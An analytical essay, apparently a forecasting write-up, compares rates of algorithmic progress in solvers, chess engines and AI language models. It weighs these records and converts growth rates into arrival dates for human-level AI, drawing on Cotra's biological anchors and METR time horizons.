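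The factor of 50 covers only problems that the old programs could solve within a day. Of the 240 problems in the most recent MIP collection, 149 were too hard for any of the old programs to solve in a day on the modern computer. The new programs typically solved these in under two minutes.

There is no good way to include problems that a program didn't solve within the time limit in an average. If each failure is counted as finishing at the time limit, the speedup is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Some researchers also multiply the time for each failure by a penalty, and a penalty of 100 with the 24-hour limit raises the speedup to 8,125, although the programs and problems are the same.

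This helps explain why published figures differ so much. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that MIP software became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, not counting faster machines. Bixby's doubling every year would mean a speedup of about 65,000 times between 1991 and 2007. But Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX that found an average speedup of only 68 times. That figure is probably too low, since the 1991 version could not solve most of the problems within the time limit. Even so, a forecaster should be wary of treating a yearly doubling as the normal rate for MIP.

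### Chess programs on equal hardware

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke first played Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against the 2021 version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which made it impossible to work out how much more computation it needed to compete.

Comparing versions of a chess engine released closer together worked better. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became about 8 times faster between those years. Giving Stockfish 3 8 times as much computation closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap, depending on which rating list was used, so better software accounted for the other 50% to 70%. All the games were fast, and the split might differ in slower ones.

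The next table compares the gains by counting doublings. A factor of 8 is three doublings and a factor of 32 is five, so algorithms contributed five of the eight doublings in chess.

| Field and period | Hardware gain | Algorithm gain | Algorithms' share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 20× | 9× | 42% |
| MIP, 2001–2020 | 20× | 50× | 57% |
| Chess, 2013–2021 | 8× | 32× | 63% |

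hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997, whereas the programs that actually existed didn't reach that level on home computers until around 2006. *can phone beat magnus carlsen at chess* (2025) estimates that Stockfish 17.1 would be rated above 3,000 at the speed of a 386, a processor from the 1980s. No human has reached 2,900. But this estimate extrapolates from speed alone, and the program would be difficult or impossible to run on such a machine.

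### Software that needs bigger computers

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had prompted these chess tests by offering a prize for them. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he argued that software better adapted to bigger computers is a third source of progress, alongside better software and bigger computers.

He proposed two matches to separate it out. The first measures how little computation a new program needs to beat an old one running on its original hardware. The second measures how much computation the old program needs to catch up with the new one running on its own hardware. Suppose the new program wins the first match with 1% of the old machine's computation, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's computation in the second. The software is then 100 times better at the old scale and 10,000 times better at the new one, and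 the factor of 100 between those gains comes from adaptation. Merge sort's gain likewise grows with the number of records. The Stockfish 3 test covers only the second kind of match, so its factor of 32 may include some adaptation.

Gains from algorithms and hardware are even harder to separate in programs that learn. One commenter on Christiano's proposal noted that KataGo, a Go program built on a neural network, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search. Older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. In a swap test, the whole difference would count as a software gain, even though training the network took modern hardware.

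People disagree about what counts as software progress. One participant in the forum thread *The future of computer chess* mocked the idea that an improvement is hardware progress if the program no longer fits into the 64 kilobytes of a 1980s chess computer. By that standard, the participant joked, there had been no software progress since 1948, because 1980s programmers had better machines than Alan Turing.

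### Trading hardware for software

AI Impacts suggested a simple model in which hardware and software can substitute for each other. For example, a poor program on a fast machine might perform as well as a good program on a slow one. If we plot hardware against software, the combinations that give the same performance form a curve. Progress in either one moves us towards the curve for human-level AI, and we could cross it at many points.

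AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015) gives the example of Go, in which a weak program with much more hardware could compete with a strong one. By the same logic, human-level AI might need much more computation than a human brain if the software is poor, or much less if it is good. A forecast based only on when computers match the brain's computing power would be too early in the first case and too late in the second.

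The time leap challenge fits this model well, since old solvers on a new machine and new solvers on an old machine each solved 124 problems. Stockfish 3, given 32 times the computation, also lies on the same curve as Stockfish 13.

But the trade seems to work only over a limited range. When Koch and colleagues raised the time allowed from two hours to 24, the old programs solved only 14 more problems. Many of the remaining 149 might have taken them years. The trade can also fail in the other direction, when a modern program needs more memory than an old machine has. AI Impacts itself warned that estimates based on small changes are less reliable for larger ones, because people have to design software to use the hardware. It added that performance may depend on the kind of hardware or on the training data, and that the curves may differ too much between problems to be useful.

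Effective compute multiplies hardware gains by software gains and treats one as if it could always replace the other. That is reasonable for comparing systems a few years apart, but much riskier if human-level AI needs an idea that no affordable amount of computation can replace.

### Hanson's puzzle

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that records like these were odd, because algorithms seemed to have improved about as fast as hardware even though the two are developed very differently. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, which hardly any other useful product had matched. Hardware is made by huge companies with large research budgets and close coordination, while algorithms seemed to come mostly from many small groups that watch and copy one another.

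The similarity may be partly an illusion. Hanson took his examples from a draft of Grace's report, and many of them came from people who wanted to show how much algorithms had improved. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gives a similar warning about a 21-year record in which linear programming software outpaced Moore's Law, because the head of a company that sells such software designed the benchmark. Sherry and Thompson's textbook survey, which avoids this problem, found no common rate of improvement.

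How people choose long-running cases may also matter. A commenter on Christiano's proposal argued that chess has a long, steady record only because nobody found a breakthrough that finished the problem early. "Similar" was also a loose standard. In one of Hanson's examples, the simulation of many objects attracting one another, hardware contributed a factor of 10 million over 30 years and software a factor of 10 billion. The growth rates are within a factor of two of each other, but the totals differ by a factor of a thousand.

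Hanson thought that if the similarity between progress in algorithms and progress in hardware is real, the two probably have a common cause. Digital technologies might improve faster because they allow more formal reasoning, though he noted that many of them don't improve nearly as fast. Better programming tools might speed up both fields, but people in those fields gave the tools little credit. Better algorithms might also speed up hardware progress, since engineers need software to design chips, but this was not the explanation he had heard either.

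He favored the reverse, that better hardware leads to better algorithms. On this view, researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but need computation to find out which ones work. For example, hippke says that the developers of the chess program Stockfish test changes by playing thousands of games, mostly at 30 seconds per game, because thousands of long games would take too much time. A machine eight times as fast lets them test eight times as many changes, or test the same number in longer games.

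Hanson soon added a second way hardware could drive algorithmic progress. People may already know a better algorithm that isn't worth using on a small machine. An algorithm with a large constant factor, for instance, helps only on large problems. When machines can handle problems of that size, programmers switch to it, and the switch appears in the record as a large algorithmic gain even though nobody has had a new idea.

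Neural networks are probably the most important case. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, writes that researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but that deep networks were widely accepted only about three decades after the early work. The type of hardware mattered as well as the amount. Ordinary processors were badly suited to the calculations, but graphics chips, designed for video games, suited them well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

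### Hanson's predictions

Hanson's explanation led him to three predictions. The first concerned serial computing, in which a machine does one step at a time, and parallel computing, in which it does many at once. By 2013, progress had slowed in serial hardware but not in parallel hardware, so he expected serial algorithms to improve more slowly too, and parallel ones to keep improving as before.

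The solver records give this some support. In linear programming, a study cited by Koch and colleagues found a thousandfold speedup from machines and another thousandfold from algorithms, over a period ending around 2001. In the next two decades, the gains were only 20-fold from machines and ninefold from algorithms. In MIP, algorithms gave a 12-fold speedup between 1997 and 2002 in one set of tests, or 64% a year, compared with 22% a year from 2001 to 2020.

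However, these studies used different problems, and researchers may have found the easier improvements first. In linear programming, the average gain from 1997 to 2001 had already fallen to 2.3-fold, while processors were still improving quickly. Koch and colleagues observed that each new idea in solver design helps with a smaller set of problems than the last. Yet they found that solvers were "still going strong" even though hardware gains had "gone mostly stale", which is evidence against a tight link between algorithmic and hardware progress.

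The evidence on parallel algorithms is mixed too. Neural networks fit the prediction very well, but MIP software fits it poorly. Its designers mostly try to reduce the number of possibilities a program must search, whereas parallel machines help by searching more of them at once. As of 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics chips. This may be changing, since *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that linear programming software has since begun to benefit from them.

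Hanson's second prediction was that algorithmic progress would slow by a comparable amount once progress in parallel hardware slowed as well. Nobody can test this properly yet, because parallel hardware has kept improving. The solver results don't test it either, because developers could still buy more processors and test more ideas after individual processors had stopped getting much faster. AI Impacts suggested looking for an application whose hardware stayed the same for years and then suddenly improved, to see whether its software improved faster afterwards. It expected such cases to be hard to find and interpret.

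The third prediction was that self-improving algorithms are less likely to make huge gains. If researchers need ever more computation to find better algorithms, an AI that improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips should soon be unable to run enough experiments. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organization Forethought, argues instead that software improvements alone might be enough to make AI progress accelerate. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit at least three years of AI progress into one year with no additional hardware, though it warns against trusting the exact numbers.

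The records of progress in SAT, MIP and chess can't settle this disagreement. Researchers made all of those gains while available computation was growing, so we can't infer from them how fast algorithms would improve if that growth stopped.

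## Deciding whether the general record applies to AI

On large problems, ordinary software typically takes between one and five years to double in efficiency. Most measurements show AI improving faster than that, but they range from less than a doubling to a sixtyfold gain per year. The estimates differ largely because people count different things as improvements and assume different amounts of compute. These choices also affect whether progress in sorting or planning software is a useful guide to progress in AI.

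### How fast AI algorithms have improved

In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. It fell 1.7-fold a year, which means it halved about every 15 months.

For language models, Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that efficiency had doubled about every eight months, or grown 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give the total gain from 2012 to 2023 as 22,000-fold. Ho's group fitted a statistical model to results from hundreds of language models rather than retraining old ones. This takes much less computing power, but developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, so it is hard to tell from such data which made the models better. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might cut the total by about a factor of ten.

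Both estimates depend on a measure that stays useful for years, and most tests of AI become too easy long before that. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale. They assigned every model a capability and every test a difficulty, such that a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

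C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share their methods and data and differ mainly in training compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Getting one year's rise from compute alone would require multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

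The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 models imply fourfold progress a year, with a confidence interval that includes no progress. The Llama 3.1 models imply twentyfold, with an interval that extends to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also got about ninefold when they looked at the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

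The 2.8-fold and sixfold figures differ partly because they cover different things. The 2024 estimate covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Test scores reflect the finished model, including post-training, in which developers use methods such as reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) to improve it at useful tasks. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. Reasoning models also cost much more to run, which a measure based on training compute leaves out.

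*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest range, 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The estimate comes from a line fitted through the models that had reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. One commenter on the post objected that the result was largely due to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that the developers of these models used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes later models look extremely efficient by comparison. The high figure may still be right about how quickly the compute needed to copy an ability falls after somebody first achieves it with a great deal of compute, but it is a poor estimate of how quickly the best methods improve.

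Developers know far more than outsiders about how much compute their models used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that recent growth in capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress. He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

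Kaplan compared models by an index of test results and by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Nearly all of that improvement must have come after pretraining.

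If public estimates of compute are too high for recent models, outside estimates of algorithmic progress are probably too low. Overestimating a new model's compute threefold lowers its b in the equation above by 0.168 × ln 3, or about 0.18, which would hide more than half a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured.

We can also compare their figures with Kaplan's claim. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. Algorithms therefore contributed a little over half of the improvement, although the uncertainty in k allows anything from a fifth to nine tenths. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% or 80%.

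### Taking the gains apart

To apply a rate to the future, we need to know what produced it. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in language models with individual inventions. They treat a compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), so a single number such as "eightfold" is only its value at one C. If the old method stops improving at some level of performance, f has no value beyond that level, because no amount of compute would let the old method catch up.

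They then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. They started with a small modern transformer and swapped individual components for older versions, including how the network represents word order, how it keeps its internal numbers within a workable range, and the optimizer, which adjusts the network during training. Most of the swaps made less than a twofold difference.

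The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching from LSTM to transformer, gives 21.7-fold, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold. Other research suggests gains of about twofold from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, up to threefold from better training data, and about 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76-fold, and 22,000 is about 290 times larger.

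The missing gains could come from methods that help more at larger scales. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and measured how the loss fell as compute grew. Some loss is unavoidable because text can't be predicted perfectly. They put this minimum at 1.9 and found that the loss above it shrank in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for modern transformers, where C is compute.

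The gain function follows from these two exponents. Write the loss above the floor as P·C^(−p) for the old method and Q·C^(−q) for the new one, and require the new method to match the old one with compute C/f. Solving for f gives

f(C) = (P/Q)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the gain grows as C^0.28, so each hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute makes the transformer's advantage about 3.6 times larger. This fits the measured rise from about 8-fold to 29-fold. The exponents for the modern transformer and an early-style one were almost equal (0.093 and 0.089), which suggests that most of the later refinements give about the same gain at any scale.

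The other change that depended on scale was the correction of a mistake. A developer has to divide a fixed training budget between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 a group led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. Under that rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that the two should grow about equally, or tenfold each. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this mistake as the one big exception to a general pattern of developers keeping such settings close to optimal. The mistake did more harm as budgets grew, so correcting it helped more at larger scales.

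Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to about 10²² operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. They estimate a 352-fold gain from the transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else, for a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for a little over 10 of the nearly 12 doublings, or 88%. Better data, small improvements they didn't test or errors in their curves might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap to 22,000.

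The extrapolation is very long, since 2023 computing budgets were roughly a hundred thousand times larger than those of their biggest experiments. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. If the difference between the exponents is a quarter smaller or larger than they measured, the total ranges from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the curve held to its measured value at 10¹⁶ operations. Extrapolating from small models has gone wrong before. The 2020 study's recommendation, which Chinchilla corrected, was wrong partly because its models were small. Few people have studied how LSTMs scale, and better-tuned ones might narrow the gap with transformers.

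The finding that the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gain is more robust than the estimate of the total. It held when the researchers varied their assumptions, and their figure for the transformer at 2017 budgets, about 77-fold, is not far from other estimates of 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold.

### A rate that depends on the baseline

Scale-dependent improvements complicate the idea of a yearly rate. Suppose the office from the sorting example has a thousand customer records, and the number grows tenfold every year. Merge sort is about 50 times as efficient as the simple method in the first year and 25,000 times three years later. Someone comparing the two methods each year would report that sorting algorithms were improving about eightfold a year, although nobody had invented anything. They would find no progress if they instead compared each year's program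 with the previous year's.

Gundlach and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in AI. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with ever larger training budgets. Compared with LSTMs, these models gain about 63% in efficiency every year, but the same models show no improvement over time compared with ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient.

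The training budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so some of the apparently steady invention may have been a few inventions whose benefits grew with those budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a training budget of 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by recent standards, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the whole period. Spread over 11 years, that is about 31% a year. By comparison, the median textbook algorithm family improved 28% a year on a billion items, and planning software improved 22% a year from 2001 to 2020. At a small fixed scale, AI may have improved at a fairly ordinary pace.

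Recent progress in AI may not all have come from larger budgets. On the measured exponents, ten times as much compute only about doubles the transformer's advantage, so the growth in that advantage always adds less than the extra compute does. If Kaplan is right that algorithms contributed more than compute in recent years, this growth can't account for most of the algorithms' contribution, and developers must also have found new methods, better data or better post-training. The work by Gundlach and colleagues stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, where many of these improvements may have occurred.

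A more recent baseline reduces the problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. Comparisons over a few months would mostly capture new methods, because compute grows much less in that time than in a decade. The problem remains for outside researchers who start from 2012.

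### Why AI may be a special case

The table compares the AI estimates. Where a source gives only a total, the yearly rate is that total spread evenly over the period.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Efficiency doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10¹⁶ operations | Language models, 2012–2023 | 1.3× | 2.5 years |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 15 months |
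| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 11 months |
| Ho's 2024 estimate | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Finished models, up to 2025 | 6× | under 5 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Finished models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 months |

A forecaster who used the median textbook family instead of these figures would make a serious mistake, because sixfold a year is a 500% improvement, far above that family's 28%. Some textbook families improved even faster, but most of those did so by replacing an exponential algorithm once, whereas AI has kept improving year after year.

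AI also attracts far more research effort than most algorithm problems. Sherry and Thompson's census drew on only about ten papers per algorithm family, spread over several decades. AI companies employ large research teams and give them huge amounts of computation for experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If progress depends on effort, ordinary algorithms should have improved more slowly than AI, even if AI is no easier to improve. This is a reason to adjust the general rate for effort, but doing so requires an estimate of r, and the estimates are poor.

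A deeper difference is that AI also improves through better data, whereas a sorting algorithm doesn't get better because somebody finds better lists to sort. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They could not compare pretraining loss because the text varied, so they used ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

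Most of that progress came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. In 2019 the standard public collection held about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers were drawing on the whole web and training separate programs to pick out the most useful pages. SAT and chess had no counterpart to this kind of progress, which, unlike theirs, could run out because people write only so much text. AI-written text might get around the limit, but Patel and Han did not test that.

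Their result may not hold for the largest models. Small models have limited capacity, so they benefit greatly from carefully selected training text, whereas a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Patel and Han also think that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a comparison of small models can't measure. Larger runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and much model research went into preventing this.

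Finally, AI progress includes new abilities as well as ways to get old ones with less compute. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, but Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's index and o3 scored 149. A measure of pretraining efficiency would rank the two models in the wrong order. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods, such as training a model to follow instructions, make it far more useful without reducing the compute needed for pretraining.

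This difference is smaller than it first appears, because ordinary algorithms also make new things possible. For example, only the newer programs could solve some planning problems within a day.

### Why the general record is still useful

In their Forethought study of whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson defend using evidence from other software. They argue that it provides a check on estimates based on AI itself and accounts for the possibility that AI's methods will change.

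The general record is a weak check on estimates of AI's yearly rate of progress. Ordinary algorithms have improved by anything from almost nothing to more than 1,000% a year, so hardly any estimate for AI would fall outside that range. The record is more useful for judging how long a rate might last. If efficiency rose 60-fold a year, it would rise by a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁷ in a decade, but fast progress in other fields has often slowed well before then. One type of linear programming software, for example, hardly improved between 2004 and 2011. AI may avoid such a pause, but two or three years of very fast gains are weak evidence about the next ten.

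The argument about changes of method is stronger, and Gundlach and colleagues provide the best evidence for it. They estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers produced 72% of the doublings in language-model efficiency up to 2023. If so, language models have had one very important change of architecture and many small refinements since 2012. One case can't show how often such changes happen, so the algorithm families, which have had many changes of method, are better evidence of their frequency.

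Those families may not resemble AI closely enough for their record to apply to it. A textbook problem stays the same while researchers look for faster solutions, but AI researchers can move on to new tasks and new kinds of training when one approach stops producing gains. AI might therefore avoid the long pauses common in the general record, though its own record is too short to confirm this.

### Weighting the two records

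A sensible rule is to rely on AI's own record while the conditions behind it seem likely to last, and to give the general record more weight the further ahead the forecast goes. Those conditions include neural networks as the main approach, growing compute for training and experiments, and a supply of better data. AI's record might get about 90% of the weight for the next two or three years, and half for a period ten years away. These weights are judgments, and people could reasonably choose somewhat different ones.

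The weights should be probabilities of two different futures. Over three years, sixfold annual progress gives a gain of about 216-fold, while SAT solvers' 23% a year gives less than twofold. With weights of 90% and 10%, the forecast is a 90% chance of something like the large gain and a 10% chance of something like the small one. Averaging the growth rates instead would give a single forecast of about 130-fold, which leaves out the possibility that progress nearly stops.

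The AI rate also has to match the quantity the forecaster wants to predict. A rate of two- to threefold a year has the best support for pretraining alone, but sixfold is a better central estimate for the abilities of finished models, with a wide range on both sides. A forecaster who uses the sixfold figure should not add a separate gain for reinforcement learning, because the test scores already include its effect.

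Several findings would justify changing how much weight to give AI's own record and the general record of computer science. If training compute stopped growing for a few years and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, AI's record would deserve more weight, because its rate of progress would no longer seem to depend on growing budgets. If algorithmic progress slowed sharply instead, the rate measured at a small fixed scale, which is similar to that of ordinary software, would be the better guide. A switch away from neural networks would also shift weight to the general record, at least until the new approach had its own record.

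Better measurements would help sooner. Repeating the comparison of LSTMs and transformers with compute budgets a thousand times larger would remove much of the guesswork from the 88% figure. Companies could also publish how much compute each new method saves at several scales, compared with the method it replaced. Davidson has asked them to release data on their algorithmic progress, and they are probably the only ones who have it for the largest models.

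## Turning a rate of progress into a date

To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how much effective compute human-level AI requires and how much developers have now. The calculation itself is short:

years to arrival = log(required effective compute / present effective compute) / log(yearly growth in training compute × yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Suppose human-level AI requires a million times the effective compute developers have today. That number is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real gap. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and the wait is log 1,000,000 / log 12, or about 5.6 years. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, the wait is 4.3 years. If it grows only 15% a year, the median rate for textbook algorithm families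 on problems with a million items, the wait is about nine years.

These waits differ much less than the rates do, because growth in compute provides a large part of the needed progress in every case. A forecaster who treated AI as ordinary software would badly underestimate algorithmic progress, but would get a date only about twice as far away.

This holds only while compute keeps growing quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) splits the fourfold growth into about 1.5-fold a year from cheaper computation and 2.5-fold from rising investment. If investment levelled off, compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year. The wait for a millionfold gap would then be about nine years if algorithms still improved threefold a year, and 25 years if they improved 15% a year.

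If Hanson was right that better hardware leads to better algorithms, algorithmic progress would slow too. Going from fourfold to 1.5-fold growth a year cuts the logarithmic growth rate by about 71%. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion, it would fall from threefold to 1.38-fold a year. Effective compute would then only about double each year, and the wait would be 19 years.

The table gives the wait in years for three assumed gaps.

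| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Gap of 1,000× | Gap of 1 million× | Gap of 1 billion× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.15× | 4.5 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| 4× | 3× | 2.8 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| 4× | 6× | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 1.5× | 1.38× | 9.5 | 19.0 | 28.5 |
| 1.5× | 1.15× | 12.7 | 25.3 | 38.0 |

If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, two people whose estimates of the effective compute needed for human-level AI differ by a factor of a thousand will predict dates less than three years apart. If it only doubles each year, their dates will be almost ten years apart.

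A slowdown would probably not start immediately, and the delay it causes depends on how much of the gap remains when it starts. Suppose effective compute grows 12-fold a year for three more years and then only doubles each year. Developers would close a thousandfold gap before the slowdown began. A millionfold gap would take about 12 years to close, compared with 5.6 years without the slowdown.

### Cotra's biological anchors

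Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known use of this method. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This is a somewhat different threshold from human-level AI.

Cotra had no such AI to measure, so she estimated the requirement from biology. For several of her estimates, or anchors, she started from the computation a human brain performs and estimated how much it would take to train a neural network of about that size. The amount depended on whether the network had to learn from tasks lasting seconds or years. Other anchors used the computation a brain does in one lifetime, or all the computation that animal brains did during evolution. Her central estimates, assuming 2020 methods, ran from about 10²⁸ operations for the lifetime anchor to 10⁴¹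 for evolution. Training GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, had taken about 10²³. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

To estimate the rate of algorithmic progress, Cotra started from halving times of about 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition data and about 13 months in the planning-software record they cited. She also relied on Paul Christiano's view that the results in Grace's six areas were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

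Cotra assumed slower progress than most of this evidence suggested. Her halving times were between two and three and a half years, depending on the anchor, which is an improvement of 22% to 41% a year. She also capped the total improvement possible after 2020 at between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold. She reasoned that all the records came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which researchers could work on directly, and that they couldn't do the same for transformative AI because nobody had trained such a system yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that some readers might reasonably adjust the rate up instead of down.

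The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

By 2026, Cotra's rate was clearly much too low. Astral Codex Ten, using a 2025 review by John Crox, reports that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold she expected. She had been fairly close on spending and the price of computation. The difference arose because algorithmic efficiency had roughly tripled every year instead of growing 30%, and because developers had also lengthened their training runs, which her forecast had left out.

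If the gap is a factor of a trillion, growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year in about 12. Counting from 2020, that means 2042 or 2032. Crox made a similar correction to Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up research, and the model's estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra's caution explains only part of the error. If she had used the 16-month halving time unchanged, efficiency would have grown about 1.7-fold a year, still far below threefold. Christiano's range for ordinary algorithms would have given 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of task, arguing that matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy target by 2019 and that progress at the frontier of AI was faster. The record of ordinary algorithms made this forecast worse because it seemed to confirm a rate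 that was already too low.

In 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. Some of this change came from better inputs, such as correcting her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. She also lowered her threshold from AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can to AI that could do most of the work of AI research, which she now thought would be enough. The ten-year shift therefore reflects these changes as well as any faster progress in AI.

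More recently Cotra has forecast time horizons, a measure from METR, the AI evaluation organization where she now works. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews a forecast she had made only weeks earlier. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours on software tasks at the end of 2026, and she had raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

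The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally and still gave only about a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026. But she no longer saw "any solid trend we can extrapolate to say it won't happen soon".

### What a slowdown in compute would do

The assumption that algorithmic progress slows along with compute has the largest effect in the table above. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast around it. In their model the time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves according to

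dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find as algorithms get better. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The ratio λ/β corresponds to r, the returns to research effort, with experiments as the effort.

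If experiments and training take fixed shares of a company's compute, then

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1% rise in training compute, with algorithms held fixed. All growth rates here are logarithmic. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

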